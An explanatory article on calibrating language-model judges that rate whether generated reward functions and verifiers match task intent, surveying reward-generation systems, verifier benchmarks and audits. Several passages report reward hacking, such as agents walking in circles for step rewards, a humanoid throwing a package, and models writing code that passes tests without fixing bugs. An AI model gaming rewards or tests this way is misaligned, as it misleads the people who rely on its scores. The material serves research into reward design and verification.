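# Calibration of language-model judgements about whether a generated reward matches task intent

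## Generated rewards, and why a judge should state a probability

A generated reward is a reward function, test suite, checking program or rubric that a language model writes to score another system's behaviour. Its main use is in reinforcement learning, which trains a system (the agent) by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that gets higher numbers. The rule that produces the number is the reward function, and the agent's resulting way of acting is its policy.

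The intent of a task is what the person setting it wants done, including the parts they never thought to mention. The reward is a proxy for that intent that a computer can measure and that usually increases as the task gets done. Training optimises only the reward, so where the reward doesn't match the intent, the agent can score highly for behaviour that nobody wanted, and further training only makes it better at getting that reward.

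Before training on a generated reward, people can ask a language model, called the judge, how likely the reward is to capture the task's intent. A reward is a match if it captures the intent under a test that people fix in advance. The judge is calibrated if its probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that, for example, 80% of the rewards to which it gives 0.8 are matches. No published study appears to have scored a language model's probabilities on exactly this question, and most of the evidence comes from related questions, such as whether code meets its requirements.

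### Clearing a table

Suppose the task is "clear the table", and a language model has written two candidate rewards for a robot arm. Reward A gives 1 point for each object no longer on the table, so an arm that pushes everything onto the floor gets the full score. Reward B gives points for each object placed in a storage bin, but does not specify whether a half-full cup should go there.

Reward A has real counterparts. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote rewards for a small grid world in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of these rewards gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect it and solved the task about 5% of the time. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid instructed to walk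 to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Under one generated reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target instead. The benchmark's own success check measures only where the package ends up, so a throw that reaches the target passes.

Reward B has a different kind of problem, which more training or better code would not fix. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives a programming example in which a user asks to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Lahiri holds that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Two users might well give different answers about the cup.

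### Where generated rewards come from

People find rewards hard to write. In a survey by Booth and colleagues (2023), 92% of the reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners who responded said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write rewards instead. The system gives the model the source code of a simulated environment and a sentence describing the task, and asks for a reward function in Python. It samples 16 candidates, trains a policy on each one that runs, and scores the policies with a fitness function F that the benchmark supplies. It then gives the model the best candidate and a text summary of how each component of the reward changed during training, and the model writes 16 more. One search has five such rounds. On 29 simulated robot tasks, Eureka's rewards beat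 those of human experts on 83%, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

In the notation of Ma and colleagues, the goal is to find a reward R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that training on R produces. F is itself a proxy for the intent. If F for the table task counted the objects left on the table, Reward A would score highest in the search. "Better than human experts" therefore means better as measured by F.

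Eureka's loop is still in use. *Weights or Skills?*, a 2026 survey of robot learning, treats Eureka as the standard example of a family that also includes Text2Reward, which revises reward code in response to human feedback, and Language to Rewards, which passes generated rewards to a motion controller. Later systems mostly change how the search works. *RF-Agent* (2026) explores reward functions with a tree search, and *MLREF* (2026) reuses modules of earlier rewards. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the writing among three roles, one for novelty, one for cautious repair and one for recombining good candidates, and keeps the five best rewards found so far in a pool. Its average score on six tasks was 2.49, against 1.46 for Eureka with the same language model, on a scale where the human-written reward scores 1. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*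 (2026) runs Eureka's loop as a baseline with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in place of GPT-4, in a much smaller search of two rounds with two candidates each.

R²E still selects rewards as Eureka does, by training on each candidate and checking a performance measure that a person supplied. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system in which language models instead derive the performance measures from a description of the task and use them to rank the candidates. This saves a good deal of human work, and it also removes the only part of the loop that a person had written. Cardenoso and Caarls also found that the average candidate fails, so finding a good reward takes several runs.

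Lee and colleagues added a vision-language model to the reward-generation loop. It breaks the instruction into subtasks, watches video of the trained policy, and gives each subtask a completion score from 0 to 1. On four humanoid tasks, policies from this system scored 0.70 for following the instruction, against 0.47 for Eureka's, while Eureka's reached the goal slightly more often. On the package task, at one point in the search, the policy already had full success but scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. GPT-4.1 produced these instruction-following scores by rating videos on a five-point scale, so they are better evidence that a policy can succeed without doing what was intended than of the size of the gap.

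The list of subtasks resembles a rubric, which is a set of written criteria that a model uses to score each piece of behaviour. Generated rewards take this form when no program can check the result. With a rubric for the table, the model might check whether the surface is empty, whether anything broke and whether liquids stayed in their containers. The criterion about liquids is included only if the person or model writing the rubric thinks of it.

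For programming tasks, the reward is usually a verifier, a program that returns pass or fail for a candidate solution. In *ExecuCritic* (2026), a solution earns 1 if it passes every hidden unit test and 0 otherwise. Language models can also write the tests. *RLAnything* (2026) uses a unit-test generator as the reward model for code, with each test covering one aspect of the program, and another model produces new tasks together with their tests. Such a verifier can pass wrong programs and fail correct ones. Even sound tests can make a poor reward if their results are converted into a score badly. *COBALT* (2026) reports that in preliminary trials, rewarding models in proportion to the share of tests passed taught them to keep producing partly correct programs, and it switched to a staged reward.

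### A review before training

All of the robot systems above test a reward by training on it, which takes a lot of compute. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per environment, for a total of up to 400 candidates for one task. Lee and colleagues list needing a full training run for every candidate as a limitation of their method, and leave diagnosing rewards before training to future work.

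Some evidence suggests that inspecting a reward before training could help. On the larger of two key-and-door tasks, Wang and colleagues trained agents on rewards from single, unrevised calls to a language model. The success rate averaged 58%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. When they crossed different generated rewards with different training seeds, they attributed 96% of the variation to which reward the model had written, though the interval around that estimate runs from 66% to 100%. For a task like this one, the reward code mostly determines the outcome before training starts. In their continuous-control tasks, training seeds and unexplained variation mattered more, so reading the code would be less informative.

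*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 in three roles to generate rewards for agents that play the video game Minecraft. A Reward Designer writes the reward function, and a Reward Critic reviews it before training. After training, a Trajectory Analyzer reads the records of failed attempts and suggests changes. The Analyzer found an agent moving back and forth to collect a reward for exploring. It also led to a penalty for having lava in view, but the agent then stared up or down to keep the lava out of view, which took another revision to fix.

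The Critic sees only the code. It checks whether the code does what the Designer's comments describe, follows the format and design rules, and accounts for facts about the game. It returns brief reasoning, a true-or-false "success" field, and a critique. If the field is false, the Designer revises the code and resubmits it, for up to three reviews in total. In the published pseudocode, the Designer revises the code once more after a third rejection and training begins without another review, so the agent can learn from a version that the Critic never saw.

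The Critic seems to help. With the Designer alone, agents found diamonds in 35.1% of attempts, and adding the Critic raised this to 40.5%. With the Analyzer already in place, the gain was smaller, from 43.1% to 45.2%. As an example of an error the Critic can catch, Li and colleagues cite code that penalises "magma" in a game whose block is named "lava". But these figures measure the trained agent's performance, not the Critic's rate of false approvals (calling a mismatched reward a match) or false rejections (calling a matching reward a mismatch).

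They could hardly do so, because the Critic was checking something else. The paper lists misunderstanding of the task among the errors that the review is meant to remove, but the Critic's prompt includes the instruction "You don't need to check whether the reward function meets the task description". Reward A, with a comment explaining that it rewards each object no longer on the table, would have a good chance of passing such a review, because the code does what the comment describes. Judging whether a reward matches task intent requires comparing the code with what people want. That is harder, and a bare true or false leaves out more information about the judgement.

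### What a probability allows

Yes-or-no verdicts are common after training too. In *CRAFT* (2025), a system for teams of robots, a vision-language model passes or fails the trained policy on each subtask, and the reward is revised after a fail. Other systems produce numbers between 0 and 1, but these need not be probabilities. When the model of Lee and colleagues gave a humanoid 0.5 for placing both hands on a box, it meant that the contact was weak, something like half done, rather than that there was an even chance the hands were in place. The critic in *ExecuCritic* also returns a score from 0 to 1, but it scores a candidate program, while the question here concerns the tests used to reward that program.

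With a probability, the people running the training can sort. If the judge gives Reward A 0.03 and Reward B 0.6, they can drop A without discussion and take B to a person, who will probably ask about the cup. A judge limited to yes or no has to put B on one side or the other, and B then looks exactly like a reward about which the judge had no doubts. The same goes for choosing among candidates. A critic that passes nine rewards out of sixteen gives no hint which of the nine to train on first, whereas probabilities put them in order. (For ordering alone, calibration is not needed. It matters once somebody acts on the size of the number.)

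Some mistakes are also worse than others. A false approval wastes a training run and may produce a policy that sweeps cups onto the floor, while a false rejection wastes a good reward and the effort of writing another. Suppose a bad run carries a loss of 10, discarding a good reward a loss of 1, and asking a person who can settle the matter a loss of 0.5. If the probability that the reward matches the intent is 0.8, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 from training and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from discarding, so asking is best. At 0.99, the expected loss from training falls to 0.1, so training is best. At 0.3, discarding is best, with an expected loss of 0.3. A plain "yes" would not distinguish 0.8 from 0.99, even though they call for different actions.

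False rejections are easy to overlook because nobody finds out whether a discarded reward would have worked. Wang and colleagues may have found some in their system, which uses a fixed rule, not a language model, to flag possible reward hacking after a short trial run. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 0.2, the rule flags the reward and the language model rewrites it. When they removed the rule, success on one task rose from 71% to 100%, and they suggest that false alarms had been spoiling rewards that worked. But each figure comes from three training seeds, and the unaltered system scored between 35% and 87% on the same task in their other runs, so the size of the effect is unclear. The mechanism is still plausible, and a yes-or-no flag doesn't distinguish marginal cases from obvious ones.

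This arithmetic assumes that the judge's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a judge assigns 0.99 to every reward it approves, but only 70% of those rewards match the task's intent. The judge's probability implies an expected loss of 0.1 units per training run. The actual expected loss is 3 units, so asking a person would have been the better choice every time.

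## Deciding what counts as a match

Someone must sort the rewards a judge approved into matches and mismatches before anyone can find that only 70% of them were matches. The claim "this reward captures the intent" is too loose for this sorting, because people may disagree about how much of the intent a reward has to capture. Scoring a probability requires a narrower claim that eventually turns out to be true or false.

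Researchers check rewards and specifications in four main ways, each of which can define a match. Under an ordering test, a reward matches if it gives better behaviour a higher total than worse behaviour. Under an acceptance test, it must accept every valid solution that people try and reject every invalid one. A meaning test requires a formal specification to be equivalent to the informal request, and a consequence test requires a system trained on the reward to do what people wanted. The same reward can pass one test and fail another, so a judge that is well calibrated for one test can be badly calibrated for another.

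### Ordering

An ordering test needs a set of trajectories, each a record of what an agent saw and did in one attempt, and a judgement about which attempts were better. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) use one, which they call trajectory preference evaluation, to decide whether to train an agent on a generated reward. Their system, CARD, stores trajectories from earlier runs, some of which reached the goal. When the language model revises the reward, CARD recalculates the total for each stored trajectory and divides it by the number of steps. The reward is order-preserving if the lowest average among the successes is above the highest average among the failures. In practice, CARD applies a weaker test. It calculates how often successes score above failures and trains an agent if the share exceeds a threshold (0.8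 in the experiments). Otherwise, it returns the code for revision.

They divide by the number of steps because an episode often ends once the agent succeeds, so a long failure can collect more reward than a quick success. But training usually maximises the total reward. Suppose a success takes 20 steps and collects 10, while a failure wanders for 100 steps and collects 20. The success has the higher average per step, 0.5 against 0.2, so the reward function passes. But an agent trained on it would do better by wandering, like the agent that walked in circles for 0.02 a step, unless later rewards count for much less than early ones.

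The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replaces the split into success and failure with a person's ranking. For every pair of trajectories that the person has compared, it checks whether the reward puts them in the same order:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of concordant pairs, which the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number of discordant pairs, which they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for full agreement. For example, five trajectories make ten pairs. If 7 are concordant, 2 are discordant and 1 is tied only in the reward, the coefficient is (7 − 2) / √(10 × 9) = 5 / √90, or about 0.53.

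The coefficient depends only on the order, so doubling every reward leaves it unchanged. Potential-based shaping, a common way to speed up learning, adds a bonus for moving to promising states and subtracts it again for leaving them. Over an unlimited horizon the bonuses cancel, apart from a term that depends on the starting state. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping preserves the order exactly when the trajectories in each pair share the same distribution of starting states. This invariance is useful in a definition of a match because two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same optimal behaviour.

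It is less clear how high the coefficient should be. In an example from the same paper, a reward for a self-driving car gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then earns 4 on average, which is more than it would earn by staying parked. Most people would rather it stayed parked. The reward gets only this one of the six possible comparisons wrong, so the coefficient is 0.67, which looks respectable despite the seriousness of the error.

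The paper also reports a user study with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners. They chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world in which the agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but cannot eat while thirsty. Each participant worked under three conditions. They picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and more than half did no better than chance. They succeeded 93% of the time when they also had the coefficient, and 95% when they had the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. Their average rating of mental workload, on a seven-point scale, fell from 3.19 with the reward functions alone to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the coefficient and plot.

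Participants worked from a "domain expert's" ranking of 12 trajectories, but the researchers had generated that ranking from the task's own metric, time without hunger. They used the same metric to decide which reward had trained better agents. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people find a reward for an objective already written down, but it is weaker evidence about objectives that exist only in an expert's head.

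Reward A, which gives a point for each object no longer on the table, can get a perfect score on an ordering test. Suppose there are four objects and the reward is given once, at the end of the attempt. In three sampled trajectories of similar length, the arm puts four objects in the bin in the first, puts two in the bin in the second, and doesn't move in the third. Reward A gives 4, 2 and 0. A person would rank the trajectories the same way, so the coefficient is 1, and the reward also passes CARD's check.

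If we add a trajectory in which the arm sweeps everything onto the floor, the person ranks it last, but reward A gives it 4, the same as the best attempt and more than the other two. There are then 3 concordant pairs, 2 discordant pairs and 1 pair tied only in the reward. The coefficient falls to 1 / √30, or about 0.18, even though the reward hasn't changed.

Whether the sample includes a sweep depends partly on luck. CARD's trajectories come from policies trained on earlier rewards, and if none of those rewards encouraged sweeping, there may be no sweep to compare. Muslimani and colleagues recommend sampling varied behaviour, for instance from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their grid world, 12 trajectories chosen this way gave coefficients that correlated highly with those from 1,200, but a real kitchen allows many more kinds of failure.

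### Acceptance

A verifier returns only pass or fail, so there is little to rank. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the usual requirement, which is that a verifier accept every valid solution and reject invalid ones. Testing this takes solutions whose validity people already know, and these should include unusual valid solutions and deliberate attempts to cheat. A reward that returns a number also needs a cut-off between accepting and rejecting.

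If the cut-off for Reward A is 4 points, an arm that uses the bin passes and one that leaves half the objects where they were fails. An arm that puts everything in a cupboard also passes, which may be acceptable, but it would fail under Reward B, which gives points only for objects in the bin. An arm that puts the objects on the floor would pass under Reward A too, and a tester who doesn't think of that case will miss the flaw.

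A short list of invalid solutions can also mislead because training moves towards whichever wrong solutions the verifier passes, rather than sampling wrong solutions at random. A verifier that wrongly passes one in a thousand randomly chosen bad solutions could therefore pass most of the bad solutions that a trained agent produces. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examines realistic verifier bugs in mathematics, code and structured tool calls, and finds that search and simple forms of reinforcement learning exploit them, producing behaviour with high reward but low correctness. The paper recommends fuzzing verifiers before training, that is, testing them on large numbers of automatically varied inputs.

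Acceptance also leaves out how well the reward guides learning, which was the problem in the *COBALT* trials.

### Meaning

A formal specification states in logic or code what a correct result must satisfy, so it can serve directly as a reward that equals 1 when the conditions hold. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) asked language models to turn descriptions of Python functions into postconditions, which are assertions about the input and output that should hold after the function runs. For "remove duplicates", one postcondition is that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list.

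They score postconditions for soundness and completeness. A postcondition is sound (they say "correct") if it holds for the output of a trusted reference program on every test input. An assertion that is always true would meet this standard, so they also measure completeness, the share of wrong programs that the postcondition catches. They collected some of the wrong programs from GPT-3.5's failed solutions and got the rest by asking it for solutions with errors.

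The two scores trade off against each other. When GPT-4 was prompted for a full specification, 63% of its postconditions were sound, and the sound ones caught 85% of the wrong programs on average. When it was prompted for a simple assertion about one aspect of the function, 77% were sound, but the sound ones caught only 52%. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better on both scores, but the trade-off matters for any definition of a match because, if soundness were enough, the easiest way to write a matching reward would be to make it check very little.

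*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) evaluates specifications using only tests, without a reference program. A specification is sound if it holds for each test's input and expected output. Its completeness is the share of altered outputs that it rules out, with up to five alterations per test. One task asks for the elements that two lists share. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the answer is 4 and 5. GPT-4's specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. It did not require the result to contain all the shared elements, so 4 alone or 5 alone also satisfied it, and its completeness was 0.6.

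Human reviewers had given that specification their top label, "strong". Among the 64 specifications his tool could check, Lahiri found at least two more labelled "strong" that were too weak. He also found three that failed the soundness check because somebody had miscopied the tests. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25. Because both the reviewers' labels and the tests contained errors, a study that scored a judge against either would have counted some of the judge's correct answers as mistakes.

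As a postcondition, Reward A requires that no object be on the table. This is sound because it holds after every good attempt. It is incomplete in the same way as the specification for shared elements, since it rules out results with an object still on the table but allows objects on the floor. Altering the final state might reveal this sooner than watching a robot arm, because a program can move each object to every place in the room without waiting for a policy to do it.

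Scores from tests like these only show whether outputs are acceptable on the cases tested. Showing equivalence in every case takes a proof, and the most developed work on this is in mathematics, where language models translate theorems into the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks proofs mechanically. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't confirm that the statement matches what the mathematician meant.

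If a trusted formal version exists, proving that it and another statement imply each other isn't enough to show that they match. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) explains that any two theorems, such as "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational", imply each other simply because both are true. A stronger prover will therefore approve more unrelated pairs. The paper's method accepts two statements as equivalent only if a chain of permitted steps leads from each one to the other. These steps are rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation or equivalence from Lean's library, changing variables, and weakening a claim, for example by dropping part of it. A statement that is merely weaker than the reference should fail because the permitted steps should not lead from it back to the reference.

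An automatic search for such chains, tested on 1,303 pairs of statements, accepted 65.6% of the equivalent pairs and none that the researchers considered different. A rejection means only that the search found no acceptable proof. The method also depends on the reference, so a candidate with the same mistake as the reference passes.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) defines faithfulness without a reference translation. A candidate is faithful if it is provably equivalent to nearly all the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as translations. Their system tests this indirectly, by generating related statements and checking which ones the candidate implies. It caught 89.6% of unfaithful translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful ones. The definition has the advantage of allowing several acceptable readings. But it relies on ordinary provable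 equivalence, so taken literally it would count any provable statement as a faithful translation of any theorem.

Nobody has a trusted formal version of "clear the table". If somebody wrote one that required every object to be intact and in storage, it would imply Reward A's condition but not the reverse, so Reward A would fail the test. Outside mathematics and programming, most of the work in a meaning test would go into writing the formal version.

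### Consequence

Training a system on the reward and looking at what it does is the test closest to what people care about, and Eureka picks its rewards this way. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), describes a careful protocol. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, six with the coefficient and five without. For each finished reward, the researchers trained agents from five random seeds, took five versions of each agent from late in training and ran each version five times. They counted how many of the 125 landings touched the target pad.

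Rewards tuned with the coefficient led to a 63% success rate, against 20% for the others. Here one of the researchers had compared the trajectories by hand, so this is some evidence that a reward that orders behaviour correctly will also work well in training. The evidence is rough because the groups were small, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points.

Muslimani and colleagues, in the earlier paper, warn that people who judge rewards by training agents on them can fit the reward to one algorithm or one configuration of the environment. Training can also make a good reward look bad because the learning algorithm was weak, or a bad reward look good because the agent never discovered how to exploit it. Controlled comparisons help establish what caused a result, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered comparison on verifiers that pass wrong answers.

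An arm trained on Reward A will probably learn to sweep objects onto the floor, since sweeping is quicker than carrying. Anyone who sees them there will call the reward a mismatch. But if the simulated table has a raised rim that the arm can't push objects over, the arm can earn points only by lifting them off. If the bin is also the only place within reach, the trained arm will use it every time, and Reward A will pass the consequence test too.

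### The environments behind a reward

Is Reward A a match on the table with the rim? Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, offer a way to think about this. They treat a written reward as evidence about a true reward that nobody observes. Their assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by the true reward, in the environments they have in mind. The probability that a designer writes a given reward is proportional to

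exp(β × the expected true reward of the behaviour it produces in those environments)

where β is larger for more competent designers. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one that the designer wrote.

Their example is a robot whose designer expects grass, dirt paths and a target, so she rewards reaching the target and penalises grass. The robot later meets lava, which her reward doesn't cover. In a world without lava, a heavy penalty for lava and no penalty would have led to the same behaviour, so the reward she wrote is no evidence of whether she wants the robot to avoid it. In the simulations, robots that took the written reward literally drove into lava more often than robots that planned for the worst of the plausible true rewards.

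The same reasoning applies to the table. Suppose the true reward is either "objects in storage" or "objects off the table, wherever they land", with equal prior probability. The designer can write either one as the robot's reward, there are four objects, and β is 1. If she has the rimmed table in mind, both rewards make the arm carry everything to the bin. She is then equally likely to write Reward A whichever outcome she wants, so the odds stay even.

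If the designer is thinking of an open table, and knows that Reward A will make the arm sweep, that behaviour is worth 0 to her if she wants storage and 4 if she doesn't mind the floor. She would write Reward A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁴), or about 2%, if she wanted storage, and half the time if she didn't mind the floor. Seeing Reward A therefore raises the probability that the floor is acceptable from 50% to about 97%. The same code can support different conclusions about intent, depending on which tables the designer had in mind.

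Whether a reward matches therefore depends on which environments are considered. Reward A matches "put things in storage" on rimmed tables but fails on open ones, and testing only on rimmed tables will not reveal the difference. Generated rewards add a complication because a language model writes the reward but the intent is someone else's. Eureka, for example, gives its model the source code of one simulated environment, which may not resemble the places where people later use the robot.

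Inverse reward design is limited as a working method. The experiments used small grid worlds and rewards that are weighted sums of features. The method also requires the true reward to be among the possibilities considered. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar good things, such as the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of designers who make systematic errors to later work, and a language model could easily be such a designer.

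### Wording a scorable question

A question that can settle whether a reward is a match has to say which test applies, in which environments, with what tolerance, and who decides. For Reward A, it might read:

"If we train five arms on this reward with our standard algorithm and test each in 100 episodes, half of them on tables without a rim, will at least four arms leave every object in storage and unbroken in at least 90 of their episodes, according to both people who set the task?"

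This question is clumsy but answerable. Without the open tables, the answer for Reward A could change from no to yes. The tolerance matters just as much. A reward that ranks 85% of CARD's comparisons correctly passes at the 0.8 threshold but fails the strict definition, and the self-driving reward would count as a match if the threshold were a coefficient of 0.6. The people running the test have to choose these numbers before they see any results, or they can adjust them to favor a reward they already like. They also need a rule for runs that crash for reasons unrelated to the reward.

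The label could come from the people who set the task, a panel of reviewers, a benchmark's metric or a trusted reference. A metric is easy to apply and consistent, but it can miss the same failures as the reward. People can notice the mess on the floor, but they may disagree about the half-full cup, where more than one reading of the task is defensible. The example counts a reward as a match only if both people agree that it is, so a split decision becomes a no. Another rule would produce different labels for the same rewards.

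The judge's prompt should also use the same wording as the scoring criterion. Suppose the prompt asks whether a reward "captures the intent", but the researchers score the answers with an ordering test on 12 trajectories. A judge that gives Reward A a probability of 0.03 because of the floor will then look badly wrong whenever the sample contains no sweep.

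## Building a set of rewards with known answers

To score a judge, researchers need a set of generated rewards, each labelled as matching or not matching the task's intent. The labels can't come from the judge, and someone has to check them, because reviewers and tests both make mistakes, as Lahiri found. Nobody appears to have built such a set for this question. The closest work applies acceptance tests to generated verifiers and provides hundreds of verifiers with documented faults.

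### Starting from solutions

Yin and colleagues built VerifierBench by collecting solutions first and asking for rewards afterwards. Its 222 tasks come from six public benchmarks for AI agents. In 95 of them the agent must make the right calls to software tools, in 80 it must leave an environment such as a shop's database in the right state, and in 47 it must fix code. Every task came with a source verifier, the one its benchmark already used. The researchers then prepared 4,993 candidate solutions:

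- 222 reference solutions, one per task
- 1,344 valid variants, which change the presentation or reach the goal another way
- 2,629 ordinary errors, such as unfinished work or a single wrong value
- 798 attacks, which exploit gaps in the checks, fake signs of success or interfere with the verification

For the task "clear the table", the reference solution might be a robot arm putting everything in the bin, and a valid variant might be the arm doing so in a different order. Leaving one cup behind would be an ordinary error, while covering the camera used to check the table would be an attack.

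The researchers labelled each case from the task's requirements before running any verifier on it. They then put the labels and the source verifiers through six checks:

1. Run the source verifier on every case and compare its decision with the label.
2. Run it again from the same starting state and confirm that the decision stays the same.
3. Link each decision to the exact versions of the case and the verifier behind it.
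4. Look for cases within a task that give the verifier identical information but carry opposite labels.
5. Confirm that the cases expose three useless verifiers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution.
6. Alter one check in the source verifier and confirm that at least one case now gets a different decision. They made 1,410 such alterations.

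When a label and a source verifier disagreed, the researchers checked the task's requirements to decide which was wrong. They dropped 45 of the original 267 tasks because the source verifier was defective. Of these, 35 were affected by the same bug in the Terminal-Bench benchmark, where the program that reads test results counted skipped tests as passes. Other dropped tasks had answer keys that contradicted the tasks' own rules, or gave full credit for an empty test report.

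These checks are good at finding bad labels and broken code, but they can easily miss a requirement that nobody thought to test. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, gives an example from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that supplies 28 of VerifierBench's tasks. In one task, an agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. A run that sends one of the requests twice still passes, because no test counts the requests. Altering the existing tests would not reveal this gap.

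### What generated verifiers get wrong

Yin and colleagues gave each model a task's instruction and environment, but none of the cases, and asked it to write a verifier. They then ran the verifier on the hidden cases. The 19 models' verifiers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best combined result, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. Tasks about the state of an environment were the hardest, with verifiers accepting an average of 27.7% of valid solutions, compared with 79.2% for tool calls.

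Most false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every case for their task, valid or not. For the nine models with task-by-task records, these verifiers produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of all false rejections. Averages like these are therefore misleading, because they make all the verifiers look somewhat too strict.

A separate batch of verifiers by GPT-6 Astra shows how much this matters. In one setting, 75 of its 222 verifiers rejected everything. The full set accepted 64.0% of valid solutions and rejected 95.0% of invalid ones, so the other 147 must have accepted about 97% of valid solutions and rejected about 92% of invalid ones, which makes them slightly lenient, if anything.

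In the same setting, 123 verifiers accepted every valid case, 76 accepted none and only 23 fell in between. This split makes labelling easier, because the exact acceptance threshold changes few labels. But it also makes many mismatches too easy to find, since running a single correct solution exposes a verifier that rejects everything. A judge could score well by recognising these verifiers and still approve others that accept wrong solutions, so its results on the ones that reject everything are best reported separately.

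The models could test their draft verifiers on solutions they wrote themselves, which gave them a chance to catch these failures. To find out why this didn't help, Yin and colleagues read the code and logs behind 16 faulty verifiers. In eight cases, the model had tested only solutions that the faulty check allowed. One of these verifiers rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`. All the valid solutions in the hidden set changed such a file, but the model's own solution changed a different file, so the verifier accepted it.

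In the other eight, the model never saw a valid solution pass and submitted the verifier anyway. For a banking task, it wrote a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless lookup, and the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. The model's trial solution didn't use the lookup, and it failed for an unrelated reason after the model had used up its allowance of test runs. The researchers picked these 16 verifiers to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is. Still, they show why someone other than the reward's author should supply the cases. An author who misreads the task will probably repeat the mistake in the tests.

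### Faults in trusted verifiers

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, found the same strictness in a system built to write verifiers. On Terminal-Bench, its verifiers rejected 97% of the cases in which the agent had done nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Three of the researchers also worked on VerifierBench, and the two projects share some source benchmarks, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

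They made many of their cases mechanically. When the reference solution was a list of actions, they removed a step or changed a value to make a wrong solution, and added a harmless lookup to make another right one. When it was a script, they cut the script short or damaged one of its output files, for instance by multiplying the first number by 1.1.

Damage of this kind doesn't always make a solution wrong. On Terminal-Bench, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions. The researchers examined these 44 and decided that 34 still met every requirement, while 10 broke a requirement that the tests didn't check. If they had labelled every altered solution as wrong, at least 34 labels would have been false. Abrich had the same problem when he repeated the last action of correct AppWorld runs. The edited run passed in 39 of 48 tasks, and a separate database check confirmed an unwanted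 change in only 6.

Zhang and colleagues also audited the official verifiers of six benchmarks, which tended to be too lenient, whereas the generated ones tended to be too strict. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, 33 of 146 verifiers rejected an agent that did nothing, but accepted at least one solution with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. Another 23 gave full marks to an agent that did nothing. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, 36 of 106 verifiers gave full marks to the reference fix with a piece removed. On Agents' Last Exam, a language model looked for defects in the verifiers' code and a second model tried to refute what it found. Of the 158 suspected defects that the second model did not refute, 91 made the verifier too lenient and 29 made it too strict.

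This lean towards leniency comes partly from the method, because removing pieces from a correct fix can show that a verifier is too lenient but never that it is too strict. An OpenAI audit published in February 2026 found the opposite problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks based on real software bugs. Its creators chose the tasks after 93 developers had screened a larger set for faulty tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 hard tasks OpenAI examined had tests that reject correct solutions.

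The choice of tasks matters here too, because a task will look hard if its tests reject correct answers. But even if none of the other 362 tasks had this fault, about 82 of the 500 (16%) would, which is a high rate for a benchmark that people had already screened.

Rajan audited the same benchmark for tests that were too lenient. He asked a language model to write code changes that pass a task's tests without fixing the bug, then compared each change's behaviour with that of the reference fix. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes, 11 of 49 tasks accepted one that behaved differently from the reference. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the number was 28 or 29 in each of three runs. The tests were the same throughout, so the measured rate of leniency depends on which model writes the changes.

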